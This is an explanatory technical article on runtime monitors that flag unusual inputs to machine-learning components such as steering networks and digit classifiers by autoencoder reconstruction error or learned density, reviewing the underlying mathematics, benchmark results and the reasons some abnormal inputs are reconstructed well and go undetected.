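# Runtime monitoring of machine-learning outputs by reconstruction error and density on a learned data manifold

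## What the monitor is and what it watches

A runtime monitor is a model that runs beside a deployed machine-learning model, called the component, to check its outputs. It scores each case as it arrives and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. One family of monitors learns what normal data look like and scores how far each new case departs from them. The score is usually either the monitor's error in reconstructing the case from a compressed version or the probability the monitor assigns to the case.

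A self-driving car can steer with a neural network that receives each camera frame and returns a steering angle. The network learns from recordings that pair frames with the angles a human driver chose, but on a new road there is no driver's angle to compare with. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, built a monitor called SelfOracle for such networks. They note that even if the best angle were known, it would be hard to fix in advance how large a deviation counts as an error, because what matters is whether a run of poor angles ends badly. They therefore counted only collisions and departures from the road as misbehaviour, and asked whether a monitor could warn of them.

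A second network trained to recognise failures directly would need examples of failure, but the worst failures occur in conditions the developers did not foresee. If the developers had examples of those failures, they would have used them to improve the driving network. Bui and Marks, in *Autoencoder Watchdog Outlier Detection for Classifiers*, describe the same problem with a network that sorts pictures into kittens and puppies. Given a picture of a kumquat, it will return "kitten" or "puppy". A third class for everything else would help, but the set of pictures that show neither animal is far too large to sample properly.

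A monitor that learns from normal data alone avoids both difficulties. Its developers need only recordings of ordinary operation, which they often already have because the component was trained on them. At runtime the monitor computes its score from the current case, so nobody has to supply a correct answer. However, such a monitor contains no information about failures. It measures how unfamiliar a case is, and whether the unfamiliar cases are also the ones the component gets wrong has to be tested separately.

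### A learned model of normal data

The approach relies on an assumption called the manifold hypothesis. A manifold is a space that looks flat from close up, like the surface of the Earth, which curves through three dimensions even though latitude and longitude are enough to locate any point on it. *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (Byun and Rayadurgam, 2020) states the hypothesis that real data with very many dimensions concentrate near a manifold with far fewer. For example, a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, or one point in a 784-dimensional space. Almost every point in that space looks like static. Images of handwritten digits occupy a thin region of it, and a handful of changes (the slant, the thickness of the stroke, the digit itself) account for most of the variation within that region.

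An autoencoder is a neural network that learns such a region from examples. Its encoder compresses a data point *x* into a short latent code *z*, and its decoder expands *z* into a reconstruction *x̂* of the original size. Training adjusts both halves until *x̂* is close to *x* across the normal data. The code is too short to hold every detail of an arbitrary image, so the network can reconstruct its training data accurately only by encoding the features that recur in it. The learned manifold is the set of all points that the decoder can produce.

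Reconstruction error is the distance between *x* and *x̂*. Bui and Marks trained an autoencoder on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, then gave it 10,000 new digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing in the same format. On a scale from 0 to 28, the error averaged about 2.4 for the digits and about 7.9 for the clothing.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds a probability distribution over the codes. For each data point the encoder returns a mean and a variance instead of a single code, so that the point becomes a small cloud of possible codes. Training minimises, on average over the data, the sum of two terms:

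loss(*x*) = −E[log p(*x* | *z*)] + KL(q(*z* | *x*) ‖ p(*z*))

In the reconstruction term on the left, E denotes an average over codes *z* drawn from the cloud q(*z* | *x*). The term is small when the decoder, given those codes, makes the original *x* probable. The other term shapes the codes through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The distribution p(*z*) is usually a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. For a Gaussian cloud in one dimension with mean μ and variance σ², the divergence is then ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). It is 0 for a cloud centred at the origin with variance 1, and rises to 4.5 if the centre moves to 3.

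The reconstruction term alone would favour tight clouds placed far apart, because the decoder would then never confuse one image with another. The divergence term draws the clouds towards the origin until they overlap. When Byun and Rayadurgam trained a VAE with a two-dimensional code on MNIST, the codes formed one continuous cluster around the origin, with similar digits close together. Unlike a plain autoencoder, a VAE gives its codes a known distribution, so one can also calculate how probable a given code is.

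### Alarms and how to count them

A case is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different distribution than the training data. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys the ways this happens. Fog or a failing sensor can degrade an image whose content is familiar. A pedestrian detector trained on summer scenes may have to detect people in winter coats. A dog may cross the road in front of a system that has no category for dogs, so no answer the system can give is correct.

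A false alarm is an alarm on a case the monitor should have accepted, and a miss is a case it should have flagged but didn't. Stocco and colleagues tested SelfOracle in 72 simulated drives, adding darkness, rain and snow. It warned of 77% of the crashes and road departures, up to six seconds ahead, and missed the other 23%. Its false-alarm rate in normal driving was 1%.

What counts as a false alarm depends on the monitor's purpose. Suppose the car drives in snow for the first time and the network still steers well. An alarm is correct if the aim was to detect unfamiliar conditions, and false if the aim was to detect bad steering. Published results use both conventions, and a figure obtained under one is a poor guide to the figure under the other.

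Both rates also depend on the threshold. Lowering it produces fewer misses and more false alarms. To compare scores without fixing a threshold, researchers plot the share of abnormal cases flagged against the share of normal cases flagged as the threshold varies. This plot is the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. It equals the probability that a random abnormal case scores higher than a random normal one. If three normal frames score 1, 2 and 4 and two abnormal frames score 3 and 5, the abnormal frame scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and below 0.5 normal cases tend to score higher than abnormal ones.

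### Input, output, or the two together

Developers can feed a monitor the component's input, its output, or both as a pair. In the steering example, these are the camera frame, the steering angle, and the two together.

An input monitor trained on dry roads can flag a snow-covered one, but its score does not depend on the component's output. If two driving networks receive the same frame and return opposite steering angles, one right and one disastrous, the monitor's score is the same in both cases.

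An output monitor needs outputs with enough structure to look abnormal. A single steering angle has too little, because ten degrees to the left is an ordinary value whether or not the road bends left. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) introduced a driving network with a richer output, which turned camera and laser images into a direction of travel for a test vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. In a later version, 30 output units represented directions from sharp left to sharp right, and the network learned to produce a single bell-shaped hump of activity centred on the correct one. Pomerleau (1992), in *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, measured how far the actual output departed from the nearest ideal hump. At a fork the output had two humps, and on a two-lane road, which was not in the training data, the hump lost its sharp peak. Over trials on several types of road, this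 departure had an average correlation of 0.82 with the steering error. The check did not use a learned manifold, since Pomerleau specified the ideal shape by hand, and it would have missed a perfectly formed hump in the wrong place.

Checking inputs and outputs together can catch errors that checking either alone would miss. For example, a frame showing a right-hand bend is normal, and so is a sharp left turn of the wheel, but the combination is wrong. A monitor trained on pairs of frames and steering angles could in principle flag it, but it would have to learn which angles go with which frames, which is much of the component's own task.

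Most published monitors score the input and infer from that score whether the output can be trusted. Ferreira and colleagues note that a significant part of research on monitoring neural networks centres on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. *MarMot* (2023), which compares another monitor with SelfOracle, explains that a frame with a high reconstruction error may lie outside the training distribution, and that the driving network may therefore be unreliable on it. Each of those steps can fail. Ferreira and colleagues stress that some OOD data are harmless and some in-distribution data are not, and advocate judging monitors by how well they detect incorrect predictions. They add that two networks can learn different features from the same data, so the monitored network may perform well on a frame that the autoencoder reconstructs badly.

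Developers accept this gap partly because input monitors are convenient. An input monitor requires no change to the component and no access to its internals, unlike monitors that read its hidden layers. Ferreira and colleagues think input monitoring works well where the intended operating conditions are clearly defined and the component is reliably free of errors within them. This is hard to achieve for a camera on a public road.

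### From normal data to fallback

Building a monitor begins with collecting normal data. Stocco and colleagues recorded frames from the car's centre camera during ordinary driving. *MarMot* reports training SelfOracle's autoencoders, for its comparison, on the same images as the driving model, because practitioners would most likely do the same. This data defines what the monitor will accept. If a few hours of heavy rain slip in, the monitor will treat rain as normal, even if the driving model steers badly in it.

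Next, the developers train the autoencoder and measure its reconstruction errors on the normal data. The spread of these errors shows how much variation ordinary driving produces, and the developers set the threshold high enough to keep the expected false-alarm rate below a chosen level, such as one in a thousand. In operation, the monitor computes the error for each new frame and raises an alarm when it exceeds the threshold.

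An alarm can affect the car's path only by triggering a fallback, which may hand control to the driver or start an automated procedure that brings the vehicle to a safe state. The alarm must come early enough for the fallback to work, which is why Stocco and colleagues measured how many seconds before a crash it came.

### Early history

Networks that reproduce their input were already familiar in the 1980s as auto-association. Bourlard and Kamp (1988), in *Auto-association by multilayer perceptrons and singular value decomposition*, showed that such a network, with one narrow hidden layer, linear output units and squared-error loss, can do no better than principal component analysis, an older linear method that keeps the directions along which the data vary most and discards the rest. The manifold that this network learns is therefore flat, and a curved one requires a deeper decoder.

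Pomerleau's *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* used reconstruction error to estimate the reliability of a driving network. A second set of output units rebuilt the 30-by-32 camera image from the same hidden units that produced the steering direction, so the monitor was not separate from the network. On a single quarter-mile stretch of road that widened from one lane to two, reconstruction error and steering error had a correlation of 0.92. The system slowed the vehicle when reconstruction was poor and chose between networks for different roads by comparing their reconstruction errors. Pomerleau attributed the method's success to a small hidden layer and a narrow range of training situations.

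In 1994 Christopher Bishop proposed checking trained neural networks with novelty detection, which looks for inputs unlike the training data. Engineers were soon using novelty detectors on machinery too. Bui and Marks trace their autoencoder "watchdog" to 1996 work on short circuits in the rotor windings of turbine generators.

In 2020, Byun and Rayadurgam widened the role of the learned manifold by proposing that a VAE could guide both the choice of tests and the judgement of results for a machine-learning component, as an abstract model of the required system does in conventional engineering. They measured how thoroughly a set of tests covers the normal data by dividing each of eight latent dimensions into three sections and counting how many of the 6,561 combinations the tests reached. They created new tests by decoding random codes into images. From about 300,000 such images they obtained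 1,000 apparent errors by a digit classifier, of which 663 remained after inspection by hand. They also tried a VAE as a runtime monitor in a prototype system for taxiing aircraft, scoring inputs by the probability of their codes. The experiments used differently configured VAEs for coverage and for test generation, so they support the separate uses better than the idea that one manifold can serve them all.

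## How reconstruction error measures distance from the training data

### The linear case

Principal component analysis is the simplest model in which reconstruction error has an exact geometric meaning. It first subtracts the mean of the normal data to centre them at the origin. It then keeps the *d* directions of greatest variance. The learned manifold is the flat subspace that these directions span, which is a line when *d* is 1 and a plane when *d* is 2.

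Write *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ for all the directions, kept and discarded, in order of decreasing variance. Each has length 1 and stands at right angles to the rest, so any point *x* is the sum of its components (*x* · *v*ᵢ)*v*ᵢ. The encoder keeps the first *d* of the numbers *x* · *v*ᵢ as the latent code, and the decoder adds up the matching components to produce *x̂*. The difference *x* − *x̂* therefore contains exactly the components that the encoder discarded. By Pythagoras' theorem its squared length is

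‖*x* − *x̂*‖² = Σ (*x* · *v*ᵢ)²

where the sum runs over the discarded directions, *i* > *d*. This is the squared length of the part of *x* that lies outside the subspace. It is also the squared distance from *x* to the subspace, because going to any other point *y* of the subspace adds a perpendicular leg of squared length ‖*x̂* − *y*‖². Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, split the distance in the same way, but divide the sum by the number of coordinates, which leaves the ranking of cases unchanged.

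Suppose the normal data lie along the diagonal of a plane, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 along the diagonal and 0.1 across it. A one-dimensional code keeps only the component along *v*₁ = (1, 1)/√2. For the point (2, −1), *x* · *v*₁ is 1/√2, so the reconstruction is (0.5, 0.5) and the residual is (1.5, −1.5), with squared length 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5. The expected squared residual for a normal point is the variance across the diagonal, 0.1² = 0.01, so the squared error of (2, −1) is 450 times the expected value for a normal point.

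The point (2, −1) is about 2.2 from the centre of the data, closer than (2, 2), which is 2.8 away but has an error of 0. Reconstruction error measures only displacement perpendicular to the directions in which normal data vary. It can therefore detect an unusual combination of two coordinates that are each ordinary on their own. However, (200, 200) also has an error of 0, although it is far from every normal point.

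### Curved manifolds and the size of the code

Reconstruction error is a less reliable measure of distance when the manifold is curved. The reconstruction always lies on the learned manifold, so the error is never smaller than the distance to it, but it can be larger because the encoder may not find the nearest point. For example, if the learned manifold is a circle of radius 1 centred at the origin, the nearest point to the input (3, 0) is (1, 0), at a distance of 2, but a network that reconstructs the input as (−1, 0) has an error of 4. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* that errors equal distances only if the network projects each input to the nearest point it can produce. Ordinary training encourages this only on normal data. For other inputs, a large error may come from a badly placed code as well as from real distance,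 and an error twice as large does not necessarily mean that the input is twice as far from the manifold.

The size of the latent code affects how much the learned manifold covers. In principal component analysis, every extra direction removes a term from the sum, so errors fall for normal and abnormal points alike. Yamaç and colleagues describe the problems with codes that are too small or too large. Suppose the normal data lie on two lines that cross at the origin in three-dimensional space. A linear autoencoder with a one-number code can learn only a single line, so it reconstructs many normal points badly and causes false alarms. If the developers raise the threshold to prevent these, the monitor misses abnormal points instead. With a two-number code, a linear autoencoder learns the whole plane that contains both lines. It then reconstructs the normal data perfectly, along with every abnormal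 point in the plane. A nonlinear network could in principle learn only the two lines, but ordinary training does not penalise it for covering more.

In a test on MNIST, Yamaç and colleagues treated the digits 4, 5 and 7 as normal and the other digits as abnormal. Widening the code from two numbers to nine raised the AUROC from 0.866 to 0.893, so the narrower code had been discarding too much. Developers cannot find the best size from normal data alone, because the error on normal data tends to keep falling as the code grows and does not show how quickly the error on abnormal data is falling with it. For their tests on several standard datasets, Yamaç and colleagues chose among saved versions of each network using a validation set that included abnormal examples, which the developers of a runtime monitor may not have.

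A narrow code is one way to restrain an autoencoder. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) explains that without any restraint the network could copy its input, which would make the error 0 for every input. It also lists other restraints, such as training on noisy inputs and penalising the network if its code changes too much when the input changes slightly. Yamaç and colleagues propose another, which they call "push and pull". They disturb a normal input, reward a reconstruction close to the clean original, and penalise one close to the disturbed version.

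This made little difference on MNIST, where the AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.897, but a large one on photographs. The researchers trained several networks on clean, high-quality images and tested whether the error would reveal degraded ones. They reported accuracy as peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure in decibels that rises as the squared error falls:

| Network | Clean images (dB) | Strongly blurred images (dB) | Mean AUROC over seven blur tests |
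|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 63.04 | 62.72 | 0.568 |
| VAE | 27.59 | 37.01 | 0.133 |
| Autoencoder with push and pull | 43.42 | 30.51 | 0.889 |

The plain autoencoder reconstructed everything almost perfectly, so its error carried little information. The VAE lost fine detail, which clean images contain and blurred ones lack, so its squared error on the blurred images was about a ninth of that on the clean ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty*, Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022) had already rejected VAEs as reconstructors, partly because the blurry output of VAEs gives even normal images a large error. The disturbances used in push-and-pull training included artificial blur, which probably helped with the blur tests. They did not include rain or underwater conditions, but the method still averaged 0.946 in rain and 0.967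 underwater.

### What a denoising autoencoder's error measures

A denoising autoencoder receives normal data with random noise added and learns to return the originals. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, worked out what this training produces. Under squared error, the best response to a noisy input is the average of all the clean points that could have given rise to it, weighted by how probable each one is. That average is displaced towards the side where normal data are denser. If the noise is Gaussian with a small variance σ², and *r*(*x*) is the reconstruction of *x*, then

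*r*(*x*) − *x* ≈ σ² ∇ log *p*(*x*)

Here *p* is the probability density of the normal data. The gradient ∇ log *p*(*x*) points in the direction in which log *p* rises fastest, and its length is how steeply log *p* rises in that direction.

The formula is easy to check for a Gaussian. For one-dimensional data with mean 0 and variance *s*², the best reconstruction of *x* is *xs*²/(*s*² + σ²), which moves the point by −*x*σ²/(*s*² + σ²). When σ² is small, this shift is close to −σ²*x*/*s*², which is σ² times the gradient of log *p*.

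The reconstruction error is close to the distance from the manifold when the noise is large compared with the spread of the data around the manifold, and it reflects the slope of the density when the noise is small. In the diagonal example, the point (2, −1) lies 2.12 from the diagonal, and the data have a variance of 0.01 in that direction. With a noise variance of 0.0001, the ideal denoiser moves the point 0.021 towards the diagonal, a hundredth of the way. With a noise variance of 1, it moves the point 2.10, almost the whole way, much as principal component analysis would.

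The slope of the density is a poor substitute for the density itself, because it is zero both at the top of a peak, where the error ought to be small, and at the bottom of a valley between two peaks. Suppose the normal data form two equal clusters on a line, centred at −3 and 3, each with variance 1. At the midpoint, 0, the density is 45 times lower than at the centre of either cluster, but the slope is 0 and so is the small-noise error. At the point 4, the density is about 27 times higher than at the midpoint, but log *p* has a slope of about −1, which produces a larger error. A monitor that treated the error as a measure of improbability would wrongly rank 4 as less probable than the midpoint.

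Alain and Bengio observed this in a denoising autoencoder trained on 10,000 points along a spiral in the plane. They plotted *r*(*x*) − *x* as a field of arrows, which pointed towards the nearest arm of the spiral and shrank almost to nothing on it. The arrows also shrank halfway between two arms, where they changed direction. The plots are only illustrations, because the researchers trained the network several times and picked the two most visually appealing outcomes.

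The theorem describes an ideal network with unlimited data. With finite data and very small noise, training includes no examples far from the manifold, so reconstructions there can be erratic. Alain and Bengio proved a matching result for autoencoders that penalise the sensitivity of the reconstruction to its input. They expected the analysis to hold for regularised autoencoders in general but gave only an intuitive argument.

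### Choosing what to compare

The simplest reconstruction error for an image is the sum of squared differences between its pixels and those of its reconstruction. It gives every pixel the same weight, so a small but important anomaly can be hard to detect in the total. Suppose a linear model keeps nine of the 784 directions in a 28-by-28 image, and normal images vary independently in each of the other 775 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The squared error of a normal image then averages 7.75, with a standard deviation of about 0.39. A shift of 0.5 in one of those 775 directions is five times the usual variation in that direction, but it adds only 0.25 to the total on average. In a road scene, a distant pedestrian covers few pixels, while a finely textured hedge may produce a large error on every drive.

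A perceptual error is designed to weight differences by how noticeable they are to people, for example by comparing local contrast and structure. A slight change in brightness then adds little to the error, while a loss of sharpness adds more. But the differences people notice are not necessarily the ones that affect the component. For example, a faint pattern that a person would overlook might disturb a steering network.

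Developers can also measure the error on the internal features of a neural network. They either pass the original and the reconstruction through the network and compare the activations, or train the monitor to reconstruct the activations. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) classifies methods that use either pixel-space or feature-space errors as reconstruction-based. Features can leave out irrelevant texture, but the error cannot reflect any information they leave out. Using the component's own layers would tie the error to information the component uses, but would require access to its internals.

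The MNIST experiment by Yamaç and colleagues gives some evidence that errors in different spaces reveal different anomalies. They trained a second autoencoder to reconstruct the latent codes of the first. An 8 had a large error in the image but a small one in the codes, because the first autoencoder had already mapped it close to 5, the normal digit. A 1 showed the opposite pattern. The complete two-stage reconstruction, with push-and-pull training and two further constraints, reached an AUROC of 0.929.

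For a control system, the designer also chooses how much of the system's history to reconstruct. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander whose state consists of eight numbers, such as its position, speed and tilt. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal flights and then introduced nine kinds of fault. The autoencoder came fifth, with a mean AUROC of 0.705. The best detector, with a mean AUROC of 0.874, predicted the next state from the current state and the action taken, and used the prediction error as its score.

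One of the faults delayed the sensor readings by a few steps. Each delayed reading was a real state from a normal flight, so it lay on the manifold of normal data, and a detector that scored single states could not detect the fault. An autoencoder trained on transitions or on windows of several steps would at least receive the relevant information. Mittag and colleagues also warn against treating reconstruction error as a calibrated probability of abnormality, since an expressive autoencoder can reconstruct some out-of-distribution inputs well.

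### Reconstructing without a narrow code

A normalizing flow reconstructs data without compressing it. It maps each point to a latent code of the same size through an invertible function, so in theory its reconstruction error is always 0. In practice computers round numbers, and Osada and colleagues argue that the flow magnifies the rounding errors for points just off the manifold, where the density changes abruptly. They trained a flow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and tested it on eleven sets of abnormal images, some altered to fool a classifier. The flow's reconstruction error had a mean AUROC of 0.949, compared with 0.662 for a plain autoencoder. On a second collection, TinyImageNet, the mean was only 0.799. It rose to 0.974 when they also shifted each latent code in proportion to how untypical its length was, which enlarged the errors of unusual images.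 The flow's error measures numerical instability and is only indirectly related to distance from the training data.

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, are now a common choice for reconstruction. Their network is in effect a denoising autoencoder trained at many noise levels, from very slight to heavy enough to erase the original. To score a case, the monitor adds noise to it, uses the network to remove the noise, and compares the result with the original. The noise replaces the narrow code by destroying detail, which the network must then fill in from what it learned about normal data. Almost any input survives light noise intact, while even a normal image may come back as a different one after heavy noise, so many methods combine the errors from several noise levels.

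The version that uses the least compute needs a single pass through the network. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) applies it to offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act from recorded data without trying actions itself. The method adds noise to a proposed action, denoises it once given the current state, and scores the action by its distance from the result. It scores states in the same way.

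Diffusion models extend Alain and Bengio's result beyond small noise. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, use Tweedie's formula, a classical identity that holds at every noise level if *p* stands for the density of the noisy data. More noise smooths the density and fills in its valleys, but it also makes it harder to tell where a point came from. In the two-cluster example, heavy noise hides which cluster a point came from, so the best reconstruction lies near the midpoint, and an abnormal point there has a smaller error than the normal points. Javid and colleagues prove an equivalent result for normal data on two parallel sheets, and show that normal points again have the smaller error once the noise is small enough relative to the gap between the sheets.

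The average difference in error between abnormal and normal data is the sum of two terms. The first compares how hard each kind of data is to denoise for an ideal model trained on that kind, and it is negative when the abnormal data are easier. The second measures the mismatch between the two densities and is never negative. When the first term is negative and larger in magnitude than the second, the error wrongly ranks abnormal data below normal data on average.

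DUO therefore adds a second measurement to the reconstruction error. It nudges the noisy image in 32 random directions and records how much the network's internal features change. Javid and colleagues compared DUO with earlier detectors on four image collections, treating each in turn as normal and the other three as abnormal. Of these detectors, DDPM-OOD reconstructs images from several noise levels, and LMD masks parts of an image and fills them in. *EigenScore* (2025) measures how uncertain the denoiser is about the clean image. The times are for one image on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor.

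| Method | Main signal | Network evaluations | Seconds per image | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMD | Reconstruction of masked parts | 10,000 | 190.85 | 0.771 |
| DDPM-OOD | Reconstruction from noise | 350 | 3.62 | 0.817 |
| *EigenScore* | Uncertainty of the denoiser | 7,000 | 9.48 | 0.838 |
| DUO | Reconstruction and feature response | 197 | 0.28 | 0.897 |

The scores behind these averages vary widely. DDPM-OOD scored 0.996 with house numbers as normal data and faces as abnormal, but 0.462, slightly worse than chance, with CIFAR-100 as normal and CIFAR-10 as abnormal. Both CIFAR collections contain similar small photographs. DUO scored 0.657 on that pair and only 0.544 with CIFAR-100 as normal and faces as abnormal. DUO did better on larger images, with a mean of 0.999 when the normal data were 256-pixel portraits and the abnormal data were animal faces and microscope images. All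 these tests compare whole collections of images, which is a much cruder distinction than that between a dry road and a wet one.

Running time matters as much as accuracy for a monitor in a vehicle. A car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers about 60 metres in the 3.62 seconds that DDPM-OOD needs, and about 5 metres in the 0.28 seconds that DUO needs. A monitor that scored every frame from a camera running at 30 frames a second would have 0.033 seconds for each. It could score fewer frames, or use a plain autoencoder, which needs one pass through the network.

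Another way to save time is to leave out the reconstruction. *InvAD* (2025) attributes the poor balance of speed and accuracy in earlier methods to denoising in pixel space. It instead runs the diffusion process in the opposite direction, turning the image into a noise-like latent code, and scores how far that code departs from what a standard Gaussian would typically produce. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) applies a diffusion model to another network's internal representation instead of to pixels, and compares scores based on the predicted noise with scores based on probability.

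## Why some abnormal data are reconstructed well

Monitoring by reconstruction error relies on the autoencoder reconstructing abnormal data less accurately than normal data. Ordinary training does not enforce this, because it minimises the average error over the normal data only. Two networks can therefore have the same training loss even if one reconstructs a particular abnormal image badly and the other reconstructs it perfectly.

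Away from the normal data, the reconstruction error depends on the design of the network and partly on chance. A narrow code prevents the network from reconstructing most inputs accurately, but the learned manifold may still extend beyond the normal data or across a gap between groups of normal data. The monitor can miss abnormal cases in both places.

### Beyond the edge of the normal data

If the normal data lie exactly on the diagonal of a plane, between (−1, −1) and (1, 1), principal component analysis with a one-number code gives the distant point (100, 100) an error of 0. Bouman and Heskes give the general argument. If a vector *c* that lies in the learned subspace and points away from the data is added to the reconstruction of a normal point at the edge of the data, the sum is still in the subspace, so its error is 0 however long *c* is. Points at any distance from the normal data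 can therefore have an error of 0. No useful threshold can catch them, because no normal point has a lower error.

The argument extends to every linear autoencoder that has reached the lowest possible training loss. Let *V* be the matrix whose columns are the directions that principal component analysis keeps. The encoder can then be *VC* for any invertible matrix *C*, so two training runs may produce different codes. The best decoder reverses *C*, and the whole network computes

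*x̂* = *x* *V* *C* *C*⁻¹ *V*ᵀ = *x* *V* *V*ᵀ

for a data point *x* written as a row. This is the same projection as before, with the same blind directions.

Most modern networks add a nonlinear step between layers, commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. In the diagonal example, the encoder could compute *h* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + 2), and the decoder could return *h*/2 − 1 for both coordinates. The sum inside the ReLU is never negative for a normal point, so the network acts as a linear one and reconstructs all the normal data perfectly. The nonlinearity helps detect abnormal points on only one side of the normal data. At (100, 100), *h* is 202 and the reconstruction is again exact. At (−100, −100), the sum is negative, so *h* is 0 and the network returns (−1, −1), which is about 140 away from the input.

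A larger ReLU network is made of many linear pieces. Far enough out along any straight line, units stop switching on or off, and the network reduces to a linear map plus a constant. Bouman and Heskes argue that this outer map can continue the pattern of the normal data, but they give examples, not a general proof for ReLU networks. The error from a small mismatch also grows with distance. If the outer map shrinks its input by 1%, the reconstruction of a point 100 units away is off by 1.

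Small ReLU autoencoders with a one-number code, trained on 100 points from a two-dimensional Gaussian, reconstructed an area well outside the data almost perfectly. Errors there were lower than in much of the area that the normal points occupied. In the opposite direction, the encoder and decoder no longer matched exactly, but the error was still low in places. Training on data along a curve produced even larger areas of low error, including in a deeper network.

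Bouman and Heskes got better results with sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large positive and negative inputs. When they used these units for the single Gaussian, accurate reconstruction ended about where the data ended. But deep networks made of sigmoid units are hard to train. Image autoencoders often use ReLU in most layers and a sigmoid at the output, which reduces the extrapolation problem. Pixel values also have a fixed range, which limits how far a camera frame can be from the training data. Extrapolation is a greater concern for monitors of quantities such as speed or temperature.

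### Between groups of normal data

Abnormal points between two groups of normal data can also have low reconstruction errors. For example, an ideal denoiser with little noise has an error of 0 at the improbable midpoint between two equal clusters, because the slope of the density is 0 there.

Autoencoders that are not denoisers can have the same problem. Suppose the data form two clusters on a line, and an autoencoder pulls nearby points back towards each cluster. In the gap between the clusters, it moves points near the left cluster to the left and points near the right cluster to the right. If its output changes smoothly with its input, the direction of movement must reverse somewhere in the gap, and the reconstruction error at that point is 0. Better training can narrow the region of low error around that point but cannot remove it.

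In higher dimensions the decoder creates a similar difficulty. A small change in the code produces a small change in the decoded image, so as the code moves from one group to the other, the decoded images change continuously between them. The learned manifold therefore cannot consist of two separate pieces. The monitor misses an image between the groups if the encoder maps it back to roughly the code that produced it.

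Bouman and Heskes found low reconstruction errors between two Gaussian clusters with both ReLU and sigmoid units. They suspect that the units responsible in the ReLU network had barely changed from their random starting values. The sigmoid network had a band of low error across the gap, where its two halves overlapped. A substantial part of this band had lower errors than many normal points, though no point in it had a lower error than all the normal data.

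### Experiments with digits

To test whether the same failures occur with images, Bouman and Heskes trained an autoencoder with a two-dimensional latent space on the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 7. They decoded a grid of points in the latent space into images and measured the autoencoder's reconstruction error on each image. One point outside the region of normal codes decoded to a shape that shared features with the three digits but resembled none of them. The shape's reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any training digit was 8.47.

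They trained another network on 0 and 1. An image decoded from the boundary between the two groups mixed features of both digits and had an error of 0.022, compared with a minimum of 1.61 on the training digits. Some normal digits had codes close to that of the mixture, so measuring distance in the latent space, another proposed remedy, might not expose it either. (Bouman and Heskes define the error as a mean over pixels. These values are probably sums, since a mean squared error cannot exceed 1 for pixels between 0 and 1.)

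The generated images have an advantage in this comparison because they come from the decoder and so lie exactly on the learned manifold, whereas real handwriting contains details that a two-number code cannot hold. But decoded images from other parts of the grid had much larger errors, so coming from the decoder does not guarantee a low error. Some low-error images were also harmless, such as an uncommon but valid slanted 1 that the decoder produced at the edge of the region for that digit.

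Whether the failure appeared depended on the random seed that set the network's starting weights and on the digits chosen as normal. In some runs a region of low error vanished after one pass through the training data and reappeared after the next. Bouman and Heskes conclude that developers who have only normal data cannot accurately judge whether a network will fail on future cases.

Real digits can escape detection too. Yamaç and colleagues used the same three normal digits in their two-stage network, which reconstructs the image and then its latent code. They set thresholds at which the two errors together flagged about 5% of normal digits. The image error flagged 96.5% of the 2s, but only 12.3% of the 1s and 10.1% of the 9s. The latent-code error flagged another 48.1% of the 1s but only 3.0% more of the 9s, so 87% of the 9s went undetected. A 9 may differ from a 4 by one short stroke,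 which adds little to an error measured over all the pixels.

The average results also depended on which digits were treated as normal. Over four choices, the mean AUROC of a plain autoencoder with a nine-number code ranged from 0.704 to 0.910.

### Manifolds that are too broad or too narrow

Yamaç and colleagues attribute both extrapolation and the bridges between groups to a learned manifold that is too broad. They tested this fault and the opposite one, a manifold so narrow that it causes false alarms, on normal points near two crossing lines and abnormal points elsewhere in the same plane:

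| Autoencoder | Mean error on normal points | Mean error on abnormal points | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, two-number code | 0.143 | 0.136 | 0.456 |
| Linear, one-number code | 1.386 | 1.435 | 0.422 |
| ReLU, two-number code | 0.244 | 1.624 | 1.000 |

Only the ReLU network came close to learning just the two lines.

A narrow code can reconstruct some kinds of normal data worse than others. Suppose a monitor's training data cover ten equally common types of road. Some features, such as brightness, vary on all ten types, while others vary on only one. Across all the data, a feature that varies on only one type has a tenth of the variance it has on that type. A linear autoencoder keeps the directions with the most variance overall, so it may discard that feature and keep a shared one that varies much less on that type of road. The monitor would then raise false alarms on a type of road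 that was in its training data. Yamaç and colleagues prove a version of this for linear networks, assuming for simplicity that the features specific to each group are at right angles to one another.

Narrowing the code does not always prevent misses. In *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025), the CMS Collaboration, physicists who run a detector at the CERN particle collider, describes a case where it made no difference. The physicists wanted to find unknown particles by their unusual jets, which are sprays of particles produced in collisions. They described each simulated jet by eight numbers, such as its width and mass. The normal jets came from collisions that produced top quarks, and the abnormal ones contained hypothetical dark-matter particles that the detector cannot register.

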